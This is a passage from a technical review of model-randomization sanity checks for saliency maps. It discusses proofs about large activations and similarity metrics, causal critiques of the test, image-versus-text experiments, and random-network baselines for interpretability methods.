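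1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(|S| / |L|).

A sum of fixed activations with independent normal weights of variance σ² is itself normal, with mean zero and variance σ² times the sum of the squared activations. Let l and s be the standard deviations of the sums over L and S. If m is the smallest activation in L, no activation in S exceeds m/K. So l² is at least σ²|L|m² and s² is at most σ²|S|m²/K², which gives l/s ≥ K/γ.

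Dividing each sum by its own standard deviation gives two independent standard normal variables, v for L and u for S. The point (u, v) therefore has a uniformly random direction, and given that v is positive, its angle θ from the v-axis is uniform between −π/2 and π/2. The sum over S reaches the sum over L when tan θ = u/v is at least l/s, which happens for a fraction 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(l/s) of the angles. Replacing l/s with K/γ can only increase this fraction, and it gives the formula above. The ratio u/v has a Cauchy distribution, and the paper states the theorem in terms of that distribution's tail. The paper presents the formula as the probability itself, but the proof shows that it is an upper bound. The probability equals this bound when the activations within each set are equal and the sets differ by exactly a factor of K.

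| K | Equal numbers of small and large activations (γ = 1) | Nine small activations for each large one (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

For large K, the bound shrinks only as 1/K, so the theorem is much more useful for strong contrasts between activations than for moderate ones.

Without the condition that the sum over L is positive, the sum over S would exceed the sum over L exactly half the time, because both are symmetric around zero. For an attribution map, only neurons that fire matter, since a ReLU that outputs zero passes no score back. If a neuron has no bias term and fires, the chance that S contributed more than L is at most twice the theorem's bound. With K = 10, this limit is about 0.06 for sets of equal size and 0.19 when there are nine times as many small activations as large ones.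 Large activations still contribute more in most cases, though less reliably than the theorem's own figures suggest.

Comparing averages instead of sums strengthens the argument. Binder and colleagues show that γ then becomes its reciprocal, √(|L| / |S|). With K = 10 and nine times as many small activations as large ones, the bound drops from 0.09 to 0.01. The average is the right quantity for comparing the per-pixel brightness of two regions of a map, while the sum measures each region's total score.

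Theorem 2 covers only one neuron rather than a whole random g. Binder and colleagues rely on the VGG-16 maps to show that the network as a whole behaves the same way. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show that, in a deep convolutional network with random normal weights, the gradients arriving at the first layer's activations are approximately independent normal values with mean zero. If this also holds for a random g on top of a trained φ, each activation's contribution to the output is the activation times a random normal number, as in Theorem 2. That would extend the result from one neuron to all of g, though only approximately.

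To estimate K and γ in real networks, Binder and colleagues recorded the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 for 1,000 ImageNet images. In each layer, they pooled the activations from all positions and channels, then compared the top 5, 10 or 15% with a bottom group that ranged from the lowest 10% to the lowest half. They took K as the ratio of the two cut-off values. They plot the resulting bounds and describe the probabilities as rather low. The probabilities are low in large part because many activations are zero, at least 30% in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. In two ResNet-50 layers, the lower half is so close to zero that the bound is almost zero too. EfficientNet-B0 has fewer inactive values, but its activation function can produce negative ones, so they adjusted the calculation of K in some lower layers.

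These estimates ignore the middle of the distribution. When the top 5% of activations is compared with the bottom half, the remaining 45% could together outweigh both groups. For that comparison, γ is about 3.2, so K has to reach about 20 before the bound drops below 0.05.

### From activations to scores

Theorem 2 covers only what happens inside the network, not explanation methods. To apply it to maps, Binder and colleagues need methods that give higher scores to larger contributions, a property they call monotonicity. If a method gives a neuron a positive score, and two inputs that feed only that neuron make contributions wᵢxᵢ ≥ wⱼxⱼ > 0, monotonicity requires that |R(xᵢ)| ≥ |R(xⱼ)|, where R is the score the method gives to an input.

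They prove this for gradient × input, Shapley values and LRP-β, a version of LRP that divides a neuron's score separately among its positive and negative contributions. In gradient × input, each input's score is its contribution times the same factor. LRP-β gives each positive contribution a share in proportion to its size. For Shapley values, adding the larger contribution to any set of other inputs raises the neuron's output at least as much as adding the smaller one, if the activation function never decreases. Together with Theorem 2, this implies that regions with large activations at the top of φ will probably dominate the map, whatever random weights g has.

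The plain gradient is missing from the list because its score for an input is the weight times a common factor, without the activation xᵢ. Guided backpropagation also never multiplies by the size of an activation, though it blocks scores at inactive ReLUs and so inherits blank areas from φ. Binder and colleagues cite its maps, along with LRP's, as showing the effect they predict, but their monotonicity result doesn't explain why guided backpropagation would show it.

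Gradient × input is on the list, but its maps change much more than LRP's in the paper's own randomization experiments. The requirement that each input feed only one neuron probably explains the discrepancy. In a real layer, an activation feeds many neurons, and under random weights its positive and negative effects partly cancel. Gradient × input includes this cancellation, while LRP rules that favour positive contributions suppress much of it. Activation size alone therefore can't explain why one method's maps change more than another's.

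### How much similarity the lower layers can excuse

The argument shows only that scores must stay low for features φ doesn't respond to. Scores for the other features can still change. In the three-input example, x₃ scores zero before and after randomization, but the score of x₂ goes from 1 to −4, and a method that still gave it 1 would be wrong. A trained classifier may also have learned to ignore some strong features. If φ responds strongly to an angler's hat but the trained g gives it no weight in recognizing a tench, a faithful map leaves the hat dark. A random g hasn't learned to ignore the hat, so the hat should light up after randomization. The test ought to detect this kind of change, and a method that fails to show it can't be defended on the grounds that φ is intact.

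The signs of the scores are also mostly unconstrained. Binder and colleagues prove one restriction, which applies to ReLU networks with zero or negative biases and to methods whose scores add up. If the class score is positive, the scores in every layer must sum to a positive number, whether the weights are trained or random. This makes two maps more alike when both networks give the class a positive score, but the sum does not determine which pixels have positive scores.

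Binder and colleagues also don't calculate how similar two faithful maps should be, although Sundararajan and Taly did so for integrated gradients. The formula for shared black pixels in MNIST gives a rough estimate for ignored pixels. If the absolute scores of the remaining pixels are unrelated in the two maps, the rank correlation is 0.27 when φ ignores a tenth of the pixels and 0.65 when it ignores three tenths.

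Keeping the signs changes the result. If a random g is equally likely to give any responsive pixel a positive or a negative score, the ignored pixels fall in the middle of the ranking and the expected correlation is zero, however many there are. SSIM is closer to the absolute-value comparison, because patches that are blank in both maps get the maximum similarity of 1. An intact φ can therefore account for much of the similarity in SSIM or in absolute values, but ignored pixels alone account for none in signed rank correlation. Binder and colleagues likewise say that the problem is worst when researchers discard the signs.

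The argument from trained lower layers also weakens as the randomization approaches the input. The first few layers of a trained network respond to almost any edge or texture, so φ then discards little except uniform areas. At the last stage, φ is the image itself and the argument no longer applies. Any similarity that remains between the explanations of a trained network and a wholly untrained one needs a different justification.

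Nie and colleagues had traced this dependence on depth in VGG-16 four years before Binder and colleagues' paper. They loaded trained weights up to a chosen layer, left the later layers random, and computed guided backpropagation maps for a photograph of a tabby cat. With all layers random, the map reproduced every fine detail of the photograph. With more trained convolutional layers, it left out more of the image. Once the trained part reached the last block of convolutional layers, loading trained weights into the dense layers above barely changed the map. So the maps do depend on learned weights, though on this evidence only on those of the convolutional layers.

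In a second experiment, they randomized one layer and kept the others trained. With a random first layer, the map became blurry. With a random layer in the third block, it stayed sharp but kept much of the background, and with one in the fifth block, it stayed sharp and lost the background. By contrast, the 2018 NIPS paper reported that guided backpropagation maps stay almost unchanged whichever single layer is random. Both results rely mostly on judging maps by eye, and the networks differed, so the disagreement may be partly about how much a map must differ to count as changed.

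Binder and colleagues could point to these maps as an example of φ determining the explanation. Nie and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation does not explain the network's decision, because its maps hardly depend on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was far larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation, in both trained and random networks.

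Their comparison applies directly to the φ argument because asking about another class changes only the weights at the top of the network. φ stays the same, and no random weights are needed. The maps for the two classes should share the areas that φ ignores, but there is no reason to expect close agreement elsewhere. Noise probably inflates the distance between the gradient maps, so other methods should not be expected to match that distance. Still, a method that returns nearly the same map for every class keeps much more of the map unchanged than the lower layers require.

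### Scoring only the responsive pixels

Binder and colleagues propose leaving ignored pixels out of the comparison. A researcher would compute a map of the activations at the top of φ, as in the VGG-16 experiment, keep the pixels with nonzero scores, and measure similarity only on those. Sundararajan and Taly did something similar for integrated gradients when they dropped the black pixels of MNIST digits.

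This would remove the similarity that comes from shared zeros but not the effect of large activations, because φ still responds much more strongly to some retained pixels than to others, and those differences carry over to both maps. In photographs, few pixels score exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off, and the choice affects the result. The selection of pixels must also change at every stage because φ gets smaller, so successive points on a method's curve would refer to different pixels.

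A more serious problem arises if the method under test also selects the pixels. Suppose LRP wrongly leaves a region blank in the map of φ's activations. The comparison would then exclude that region, along with the evidence of the error. Covering parts of the image and recording the change in φ(x) would avoid this, but it would require many more runs of the network and a decision about what to cover the pixels with.

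### Randomizing from the input upwards

Randomizing from the bottom layer up instead destroys the learned features first, so no trained φ remains to shape what the upper layers receive. In the first version of their paper, Binder and colleagues wrote that this order could have different and "ecologically valid" properties, because it removes the strongly activated features from which Theorem 2 starts. The version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023 adds a more cautious sentence, that this order "might be partially addressing" the issue of large activations, but they did not test it.

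*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares randomization starting at the output, the usual order, with randomization starting at the input, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs. In both orders, accuracy fell to about 0.001, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was random. But the maps' SSIM generally fell faster when randomization started at the input, where every method got a better result and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a version of LRP that uses only positive contributions, had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order but appeared much more sensitive in this one. The same loss of accuracy can therefore accompany very different amounts of change in the maps, depending on which layers remain trained.

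The paper also examined LRP maps of an intermediate layer's output and of the final output. Randomizing the first layer changed both maps, while randomizing the last layer changed only the final-output map, and changed it less. The intermediate map could not have changed when the last layer was randomized, because a layer's output does not depend on the weights above it. The larger change in the final-output map when the first layer was randomized is better evidence that the bottom-up order disturbs the explanation more.

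However, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. If intact lower layers were the main reason some methods did worse than others, randomizing those layers first should have reordered the methods. The paper suggests that other influences, such as SSIM's sensitivity to noise, may have kept the ranking stable, and recommends more experiments before researchers adopt bottom-up randomization.

Starting the randomization at the input also preserves some structure. A random first layer still receives the photograph, and random filters can pick out its edges. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Theorem 2 applies to the image itself, with bright pixels as the large activations. The trained layers above receive scrambled features in roughly the original spatial arrangement. Skip connections also carry signals past random blocks.

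However, the early stages of bottom-up randomization can't expose a method that ignores the upper layers. Guided backpropagation is the obvious example, because its maps depended little on the dense layers in Nie and colleagues' experiments. Its maps change when the convolutional weights do, so it looks better in the bottom-up order, even though it still gives nearly the same map for every class. Top-down randomization is well suited to catching that fault because it changes the weights that distinguish classes without changing the features. A method can therefore score well early in either order by depending on only part of the network.

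Researchers randomize layers in both orders. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) starts at the input to check whether the uncertainty attached to an explanation rises as the model loses its training. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests avoiding the choice of order by comparing the trained network only with a fully randomized one, which has no trained φ. That works only if the randomization is complete. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes from the output down and reports the similarity at what it calls full randomization, but the normalization layers in its ResNet-50 keep their trained values. In its vision transformer, so do the normalization layers and the weights that produce the queries, keys and values for attention, which determine how information moves between parts of the image. Similarity at that endpoint may still come partly from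 what the network learned.

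## Tasks on which trained and untrained networks should give similar maps

A fully randomized network has no trained layers left to make its map resemble the trained network's, but the input image can still make the two maps similar. In an MNIST image, for example, the background pixels match a black baseline, so they contribute nothing relative to it, whatever the weights. A correct map of the pixels' contributions must therefore put all its nonzero scores on the digit, whether the network is trained or random.

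Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turn this case into a general objection. If the correct map for the trained network and a reasonable map for the random one both show the digit, their similarity is no evidence against the method that produced them. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where most photographs contain one centred object that matches the label. They accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for debugging it, but deny that similar maps on these two datasets show that a method ignores the model.

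The objection justifies similarity in the digit's outline better than similarity in the scores inside it. Suppose that three inked pixels, each with value 1, have weights 3, 1 and 2 in a trained linear network and 2, −3 and 1 in a random one. Both gradient × input maps are blank off the digit, but the middle pixel changes from the weakest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it. The black background would not justify a method that gave these pixels the same scores, signs included, for both networks.

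### A causal graph of the test

Yona and Greenfeld restate the test as a question about cause and effect, using a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their graph has four variables:

- T, the task, meaning a distribution of images and labels
- X, the image
- M, the choice between the network trained on the task and an untrained one
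- S, the resulting map

Arrows run from the image (X) and the network (M) to the map (S), because a map can depend on both. Arrows also run from the task (T) to M, because the task determines what the trained network learned, and from T to X, because the test images come from the task.

The 2018 test asks how far the choice of M affects S. In this graph, M and S are also connected by a second route, M ← T → X → S, which causal inference calls a back-door path. MNIST, for example, trains the network to look at digits and also supplies test images that contain nothing else. The standard remedy is to compare the two networks within each task and then average over the tasks:

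Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the untrained network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x came from task t. If the sum includes only natural tasks such as ordinary digit recognition, the formula reduces to the 2018 test. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason for that restriction when the aim is to rule out a method altogether.

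Their term for the problem, "confounding", is open to dispute. The 2018 test gives both networks the same image, which already blocks any confounding path through the image. The researcher also sets the weights directly, so any difference between the maps is an effect of the weights. The task changes the size of that effect, so statisticians would call it an effect modifier. The practical complaint holds under either term, because an effect close to zero on MNIST may still be large on another task.

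### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld created tasks on which trained and untrained networks should give similar maps. They compared plain gradients with guided backpropagation because the two methods differ only in how they treat ReLUs, yet plain gradients had passed the 2018 test and guided backpropagation had failed it.

In their simplest task, half of the MNIST images have half of the digit deleted, and the network has to tell these images from intact ones. (The bottom half is missing according to the paper's text, but the top half according to a caption.) They trained a convolutional network to perfect accuracy on this task and computed guided backpropagation maps for intact digits. These maps clearly differed from the random network's, although the 2018 paper had found almost no difference for an ordinary digit classifier.

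An intact digit could have come from either task. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, the digit is twice as likely to have come from ordinary MNIST, where every digit is intact, so the weights in the formula are 2/3 and 1/3. With no difference on the ordinary task, Λ is a third of the difference on the new one, so it isn't zero. A nonzero Λ shows some sensitivity to the model, but its size is a poor measure of how much, because adding more ordinary tasks to the sum would shrink it. Differences with opposite signs can also cancel. If a pixel's score rises by 0.1 on the ordinary task and falls by 0.2 on the new one, Λ is zero for that pixel even though training changed its score both times.

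The other experiments put more than one object in the image. In one, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, each to a test accuracy of 0.99. For the same image, both methods highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both sets of maps looked different from the random network's.

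For photographs, they used TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and divided ten classes into two groups of five. They made each image by placing a picture from the first group (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream or gondola) next to one from the second (wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone or baboon), in random positions. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs to a test accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.2 for random guessing among the five labels.

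In an image of an espresso beside a baboon, the maps for the random network and for the pretrained ResNet-18 before fine-tuning highlighted both halves. After fine-tuning, both methods highlighted only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld had paired the pictures at random, so the baboon carried no information about which first-group object was beside it. They therefore knew which half a good classifier should rely on, which nobody knows for an ordinary photograph, but they knew this only at the level of whole objects. The network might still use the baboon to work out which half to ignore, and it may have relied on the wrong half in the nearly one quarter of pairs it mislabels.

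The evidence is also limited because it covers only two methods, and Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, without the similarity scores used in the 2018 paper. A viewer who knows that the espresso is the right answer may be too ready to see it in the map.

These experiments also never compare one network's maps for two different classes in the same image. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for every class, but its maps did depend on the trained convolutional layers. Networks trained on different tasks usually have different convolutional filters. A method could therefore show what the filters respond to, ignore the class, and still produce all the differences that Yona and Greenfeld report.

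### What a difference on one task establishes

A method is wholly insensitive to the model only if its maps never depend on the model, for any task or image. The half-deleted digits are a clear counterexample for guided backpropagation, so they refute the most damaging criticism of it, that its maps carry no information about any model.

The new tasks show that guided backpropagation can reveal something about a model, but not whether it does so on the images people usually give it. A method could return accurate maps for images with two objects and the output of an edge detector for everything else. It would pass the corrected test, since Λ would be nonzero for the paired images, but it would be useless for a photograph of a single bird.

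The defence works only if the correct maps for trained and random networks are nearly the same on those images. That is plausible for the outline of an MNIST digit. It is less plausible for guided backpropagation on photographs, because Nie and colleagues' map of a tabby cat from a network with random weights reproduced the background as well as the cat. For the children's X-rays in the 2018 paper, both maps could be correct only if the trained network relied on the same fine details of the hand as an untrained one. That is possible, but the similarity of the maps can't establish it.

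Once the test includes tasks like Yona and Greenfeld's, gradients and guided backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the corrected condition "may be too weak to provide meaningful distinctions" among existing methods. They do not conclude that guided backpropagation is a good method. Something like an edge detector would still fail, but almost any method that uses the weights could pass, because its maps only have to change on some task.

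This makes the test hard to use for choosing a method. It separates methods on ordinary tasks, though some of the separation may come from the images, and it hardly separates them at all once specially designed tasks are included. Yona and Greenfeld propose comparing several methods to find the best one for a given task, rather than trying to rule methods out in general. The comparison would use partly artificial images for which the right answer is known.

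### Integrated gradients on images and on text

The test's result can also change with the type of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran top-down randomization on an Inception image classifier and on a pretrained BERT language model that they had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They concentrated on integrated gradients, which they computed both in the usual form and without the input multiplier, x − x̄.

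On images, maps from the usual version kept the visible structure of the photograph, as in the 2018 paper. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM with the original maps was roughly half that of the usual version. On text, the scores from both versions changed as soon as the top layer was random, and their median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero. By the usual reading of the test, the same method would fail on photographs and pass on film reviews.

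Much of the gap comes from how the multiplier enters each score. In a greyscale image, a pixel's score is a single product, (x − x̄)g, where g is the averaged gradient. A word or part of a word (a token) enters BERT as a vector of hundreds of numbers, and its score is the sum of such products over the whole vector:

Σₖ (xₖ − x̄ₖ)gₖ.

Suppose random weights make the gradients independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A pixel's score then has standard deviation σ|x − x̄|, and a token's has σ‖x − x̄‖, where the double bars denote vector length. With a black baseline, pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.1 have typical scores that differ by a factor of nine, so the photograph remains visible in the map. If ‖x − x̄‖ is 1.5 for one token and 1.2 for another, their typical scores differ by a factor of only 1.25. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that the multiplier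 varies little across tokens and that positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

But the choice of similarity score exaggerates the contrast. The main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. An appendix also reports Spearman correlations, which on Inception dropped almost to zero once the last layer was randomized, with or without the multiplier. By that score, the image and text results agree and the multiplier makes little difference.

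Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the squared error in a map's predictions of changes in the network's output. For the usual version on Inception, it was 2.8 in the trained network, about 1,200 after two stages of randomization and nearly 13 million after three. They think the random weights made the function less smooth, which made their numerical estimate of the integral less accurate. Infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, which may account for part of the increase. Still, a map may describe a randomized network poorly, in which case its distance from the original map is partly error. On BERT, infidelity stayed tiny throughout.

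They recommend computing maps with and without the multiplier and comparing them to see how much of a map is simply the input. The experiments were small, with ten random draws of the weights per layer and averages over ten examples. The experiments also don't show that text is immune to the problem Yona and Greenfeld describe. In a short review with one strongly emotional word, a trained network should rely on that word, and a random network might also respond strongly to it if the word's vector happened to be unusually long.

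### Objects and words in untrained networks

Yona and Greenfeld assume that an untrained network already responds to the objects in an image, and both critics and defenders of the test accept some version of this. To support their conjecture that architecture influences the maps, Adebayo and colleagues cited a finding that a classifier using the features of a random three-layer convolutional network, the same type they tested on MNIST, has an error rate of only 2%. Yona and Greenfeld start from much the same fact but conclude that the resemblance between maps may not be due to a flaw in the method.

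Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, measured the effect for object location. They summed the activations in the last convolutional layer at each position, kept the positions where the sum was above average, and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

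| Method | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, summed activations | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| ViT-Base (a vision transformer), summed activations | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-50, activations weighted by class | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

A box around the whole image is often correct because the object fills much of the picture. The random ResNet-50 achieved about 70% of the trained network's gain over this baseline on ImageNet and nearly 90% on the birds. A random Inception v3, the architecture in the main 2018 experiment, scored 52.2% on ImageNet. Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off smooth regions as the signal passes through more layers. Removing layers or replacing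 the ReLUs with sigmoid units lowered the random network's accuracy, which fits the conjecture. The random vision transformer barely beat the whole-image box on ImageNet, so there is less reason to expect similar maps from trained and untrained networks with that architecture.

The third row is evidence against applying this excuse to every method. It uses class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that sums the feature maps after multiplying each by its weight for the chosen class. With random weights, its boxes on ImageNet were worse than a box around the whole image. The activations are still concentrated on the object, but random class weights can make their weighted sum there negative, so the map's highest values may lie elsewhere. Even a correct class map of an untrained network may therefore fail to highlight the object. Yona and Greenfeld's argument is strongest for methods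 that ignore class or discard signs when combining activations.

The same problem arises for the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies. Another language model described each feature in words, then used the description to identify where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger Pythia models, it scored similarly on features from trained and random networks. Scores fell close to chance when each occurrence of a token was given a new random vector, so the method does need some consistent structure in the input. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained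 networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be describing the random network correctly, since a random network does pass on information about which token it received. Alternatively, the interpretability score may be too lenient. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values, and these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Both explanations could be true. Some structure in untrained networks would not make explanations alike. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers assign much higher probability to certain next tokens, but which tokens these are changes with the random seed.

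*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish, proposes treating random networks as a statistical baseline. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

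The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 random BERTs at any layer. The words themselves already carried some information about sentiment, and it survived the random layers. The trained network's advantage over the random ones is the relevant measure of what training added.

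The paper suggests that for attribution methods, the score could be the correlation between a map's values and the actual effects of changing the input. With this score, comparing the trained network with random ones can mislead. In a linear network, gradient × input perfectly predicts the effect of setting each pixel to black, whatever the weights. The trained network and all 100 random ones would score 1, and p would be 101/101 = 1. A researcher who took that result as a failure would reject a method that had described all 101 networks correctly.

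## Why passing the test does not show that an explanation is good

When the test includes Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, almost any method that uses the weights can pass. The ordinary test has a similar weakness, because a method can get the best possible scores without describing the network at all.

### A map made of noise

Suppose a method feeds all of a network's weights into a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a single number that changes completely if one digit of the file changes. The method uses that number to seed a random-number generator, which fills the map with one value per pixel. A given seed always produces the same values, so the method always produces the same map for a given network, whatever the photograph.

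This method's seed depends on every weight, so randomizing the top layer changes the whole map. The similarity score drops to zero at the first stage and stays there, apart from chance variation, which for maps of 224 × 224 pixels is typically only about 0.004 in either direction. The result is the same if the researcher keeps the signs of the scores, randomizes one layer at a time, or starts from the input end. Hardly any real method has a curve this good, yet a user can learn nothing from the map about what the network responds to.

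The noise map passes because the test in the 2018 NIPS paper rejects a method only if its map stays the same when it should change, and the noise map changes whenever the weights do. But a faithful method should give the same map after some weight changes, such as a swap of two hidden units that leaves the network's function the same. The noise map changes completely under that swap, and the test misses this fault because it can detect only maps that change too little.

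Nobody would publish such a method, and the example refutes only the claim that passing makes a method good. A diluted version is a more practical worry. Suppose that a method's maps before and after randomization have a correlation of r, and that someone adds seeded noise with q times the variance of the maps. The noise in one map is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance stays the same, while both variances grow by a factor of 1 + q. The correlation becomes

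r / (1 + q).

If a method's maps from before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.9, that would normally count as a clear failure. Adding independent noise to each map lowers the correlation to 0.45 when the noise has the same variance as the signal, and to 0.18 when it has four times the variance. The added noise makes the maps harder to read and no more informative about what the network computes.

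### Why unrelated maps score best

Binder and colleagues prove that the common similarity scores share this weakness. They begin with SSIM. For each patch of two maps A and B, μ_A and μ_B are the average scores, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be high in the same places. The similarity of the two patches is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

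where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly blank.

Their Theorem 1 takes the averages as fixed and assumes that the covariance is not negative. Only the second factor contains σ_AB, and it grows as σ_AB grows, so it is smallest when the covariance is zero. The first factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because 2|μ_A μ_B| is at most μ_A² + μ_B². At zero covariance, the similarity is therefore no more than

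C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

For scores that run from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.04 and the covariance is zero, the second factor is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01. If the maps instead have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.02 and the factor rises to 0.0409 / 0.0809, or about 0.51. Any resemblance between the two maps makes the result worse, even if the two networks share something that would justify it.

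Negative covariance complicates this only slightly. A correlation of −0.5 gives a factor of about −0.48, so a method that partly reversed its maps would beat noise, which scores about 0.01, if the researcher counted the lowest number as the best. But the theorem concerns absolute values, under which −0.48 is much worse than 0.01.

The constant C₂ puts faithful maps at a further disadvantage, because both factors are 1 for any patch that is blank in both maps. Suppose the sky fills 30% of a photograph and the trained lower layers ignore it. Suppose also that a correct method's maps are blank there and unrelated everywhere else. Their average SSIM is about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.31. Seeded noise has no blank patches and scores about 0.01, so the test would rank it well ahead of a method that was right about both networks.

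In the supplement to their paper, Binder and colleagues extend the result to Spearman's rank correlation, which is the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. As long as the covariance of the ranks isn't negative, the lowest possible value is zero, and unrelated maps reach it. They also claim that the ranks have non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do. This isn't true in general, since one pixel with a huge score in both maps can outweigh an opposite trend in all the others when the covariance is computed from scores, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

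Measuring distance instead of similarity doesn't remove the problem. After the root-mean-square scaling that they prefer, Binder and colleagues take the average squared difference:

E[(A/√E[A²] − B/√E[B²])²] = 2 − 2·E[AB] / √(E[A²]·E[B²]).

Higher scores are considered better here. Identical maps score 0, and a map and its negative score 4. Because E[AB] = σ_AB + μ_A μ_B, zero-mean maps with zero covariance score 2, and zero-mean maps can score higher only if their covariance is negative.

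In experiments by Binder and colleagues, which averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of three networks, gradient and integrated gradients maps scored close to 2. They call this "conspicuous", because noise in the gradients would produce it. But correct maps can also score about 2 if they are unrelated. For example, the gradient maps of two linear models with independent, zero-mean random weights are unrelated, even though both are exactly right. A score near 2 means that the maps have little in common, but we cannot tell why from the score alone. Binder and colleagues also conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the amount of noise in the method, and this objection does not undermine that conclusion.

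### Gradient noise

How much real methods benefit depends on how noisy gradients are. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this noise in networks with random weights to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. A 50-layer residual network fell between the two.

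The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths to the output on which every ReLU is active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half the units in each layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both of two typical inputs, so half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. Each layer therefore halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, and after L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L.

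A function of one variable shows what this can do to an explanation:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x + θ).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, give or take 0.02, so it is reasonable to say that x = 1 contributes about 1. The gradient is 1 + 10·cos(1000x + θ), which ranges from −9 to 11. Replacing θ with a random number changes the output by at most 0.02 but can change the gradient by as much as 20. In the randomization test, the gradient would look highly sensitive to θ, even though θ barely affects the output.

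The gradient here is correct for a user who wants the local rate of change. The swing is noise only to a user who wants to know what x contributes overall. Binder and colleagues have that second user in mind when they describe the gradient in deep networks as "largely decoupled from the actual prediction".

Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover the randomization test. It applies to fully connected networks before training, and they expect the noise to lessen during training. It also compares one network's gradients for two inputs, while the test compares two networks' gradients for one input. However, the test always involves a network with some random weights, and one noisy map is enough to bring the covariance to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues thought that random weights made the function less smooth, and they suggest that its gradients become noisier too. If so, a gradient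 method could get a low similarity score even if its map of the trained network had no noise.

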